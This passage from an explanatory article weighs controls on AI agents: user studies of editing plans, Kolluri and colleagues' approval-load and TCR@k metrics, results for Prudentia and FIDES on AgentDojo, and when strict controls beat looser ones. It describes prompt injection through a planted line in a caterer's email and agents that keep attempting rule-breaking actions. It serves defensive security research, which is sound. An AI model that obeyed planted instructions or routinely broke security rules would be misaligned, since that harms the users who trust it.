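The average differences weren't statistically significant, but the effects were clear in some errands. In the currency errand, the plan put both trades into one step, and the agent could carry out only one action per step. Participants who could edit the plan sometimes noticed and split the step. Those who could correct every action but not edit the plan never succeeded, because they couldn't add the missing trade.

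In the trip errand, the plan was correct, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Participants who could correct the agent's actions did much better on this errand. Editing the plans lowered the quality of all three that had been correct, and success on the alarm errand also fell.

Most participants trusted the flawed plans. Among those who couldn't edit them, 79% to 97% said they trusted each flawed plan to produce the right outcome. He and colleagues suggest that the plans' clear structure made them look convincing. One participant reported mostly leaving the plans alone because "they looked fine". All three flawed plans were for the riskier errands, so the researchers couldn't fully separate the effect of the flaws from that of the risk.

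Participants who worked on the plan also reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration, and those who took part at either stage were less confident in the plan. These burdens use up a compliance budget. But the experiment didn't let anyone switch to a less controlled mode, so it can't show whether frustrated participants would have done so.

### Counting approvals

If interruptions drive people away from a control, developers should measure them alongside task success. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, propose a way to do this. Kolluri and colleagues define autonomy as the share of consequential actions, such as payments, that an agent can carry out without human approval while staying secure. They measure it in two ways:

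```
approval load = total approvals needed in the tasks the agent completed
TCR@k         = share of all tasks completed with at most k approvals each
```

TCR@0 is the task completion rate (TCR) when the agent gets no approvals, and TCR@∞ is the rate when it can get as many as it needs. The researchers point out that earlier tests gave secure agents no approvals and compared them with undefended agents that effectively had unlimited ones. Some of the measured loss therefore came from a difference in human help.

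The paper's own agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES, which hides untrusted text from its planner. Prudentia is also given the security rules, so it can look for a way to do the task without breaking them. The table gives results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini.

| Agent | When it needs approval | Completed with no approvals | Approval load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reactive agent | Before every consequential action | 24% | 48 |
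| Reactive agent with security rules | When an action breaks a rule | 36% | 32 |
| FIDES | When an action breaks a rule | 50% | 19 |
| Prudentia | When an action breaks a rule | 59% | About 17 |

With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19 approvals, about half of the 37 that FIDES needed. Prudentia's task completion rate was 2.5 percentage points lower, at about 73% compared with 76%.

Prudentia avoids some approvals by asking the user to vouch for a document instead of each action. If an email contains ten jobs, the user can confirm once that the email is trustworthy, and the agent then does all ten. But if the office manager vouched for the caterer's email and overlooked a planted line asking for other suppliers' invoices, the agent would trust that line too. Users may be better off making one careful decision than ten careless ones, but a mistake in that decision has larger consequences.

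Prudentia needed no approvals on WASP, a benchmark in which agents post comments or vote on posts on copies of GitLab and Reddit. The ordinary agent needed between one and four per task on average. Prudentia also completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent with every model. Neither commenting nor voting depends on what the agent reads, so a fixed plan would probably have worked too. Approvals are harder to avoid on data-dependent tasks, where a fixed plan is also most likely to stop.

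The approval load probably understates how often a real user would be interrupted, because it leaves out failed tasks. In most of those, the agent repeatedly attempted actions that broke the rules. The researchers assume a person would soon stop such a run, but that person would already have dealt with several pointless requests, and that kind of experience makes a less controlled mode attractive.

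### A strict control that people sometimes skip

A strict control may be worth having even if people sometimes turn it off. Suppose a fixed plan stops every attack of a certain kind while it is on, and a looser control that nobody turns off stops 60%. The fixed plan prevents more harm as long as people turn it off less than 40% of the time.

The barcode systems support this argument. Nurses at the four hospitals with override records often overrode the systems, yet in a later year 23,828 alerts, about 65 a day, apparently led staff to switch to a different drug or patient. Some overrides may also have been right, such as when a patient needed a drug too urgently for staff to scan it.

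A control that stays on can also fail if people stop paying attention to it. Anthropic's testers had approval prompts throughout their sessions and caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The automatic check that Anthropic now uses by default caught 89% of the same commands without asking anyone. A fixed plan that stopped all of them would do better than the testers even if people turned it off 86% of the time, but it would have to stay on more than 89% of the time to do better than the automatic check. This comparison is illustrative, because the commands were obviously dangerous and a fixed plan might not stop them all. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its product works.

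The simple calculation assumes that people skip the control at random. They probably skip a fixed plan more often on data-dependent tasks, where it is most frustrating. Those tasks may also attract a large share of the attacks, because the agent acts on what other people have written. Suppose the manager turns the plan off for only 20 of every 100 tasks, but half of all attacks arrive in those 20. The plan is then on for 80% of her tasks but protects her from at most 50% of the attacks. If she turns it off for the caterer's email and forgets to turn it back on, it won't protect her from any later attacks.
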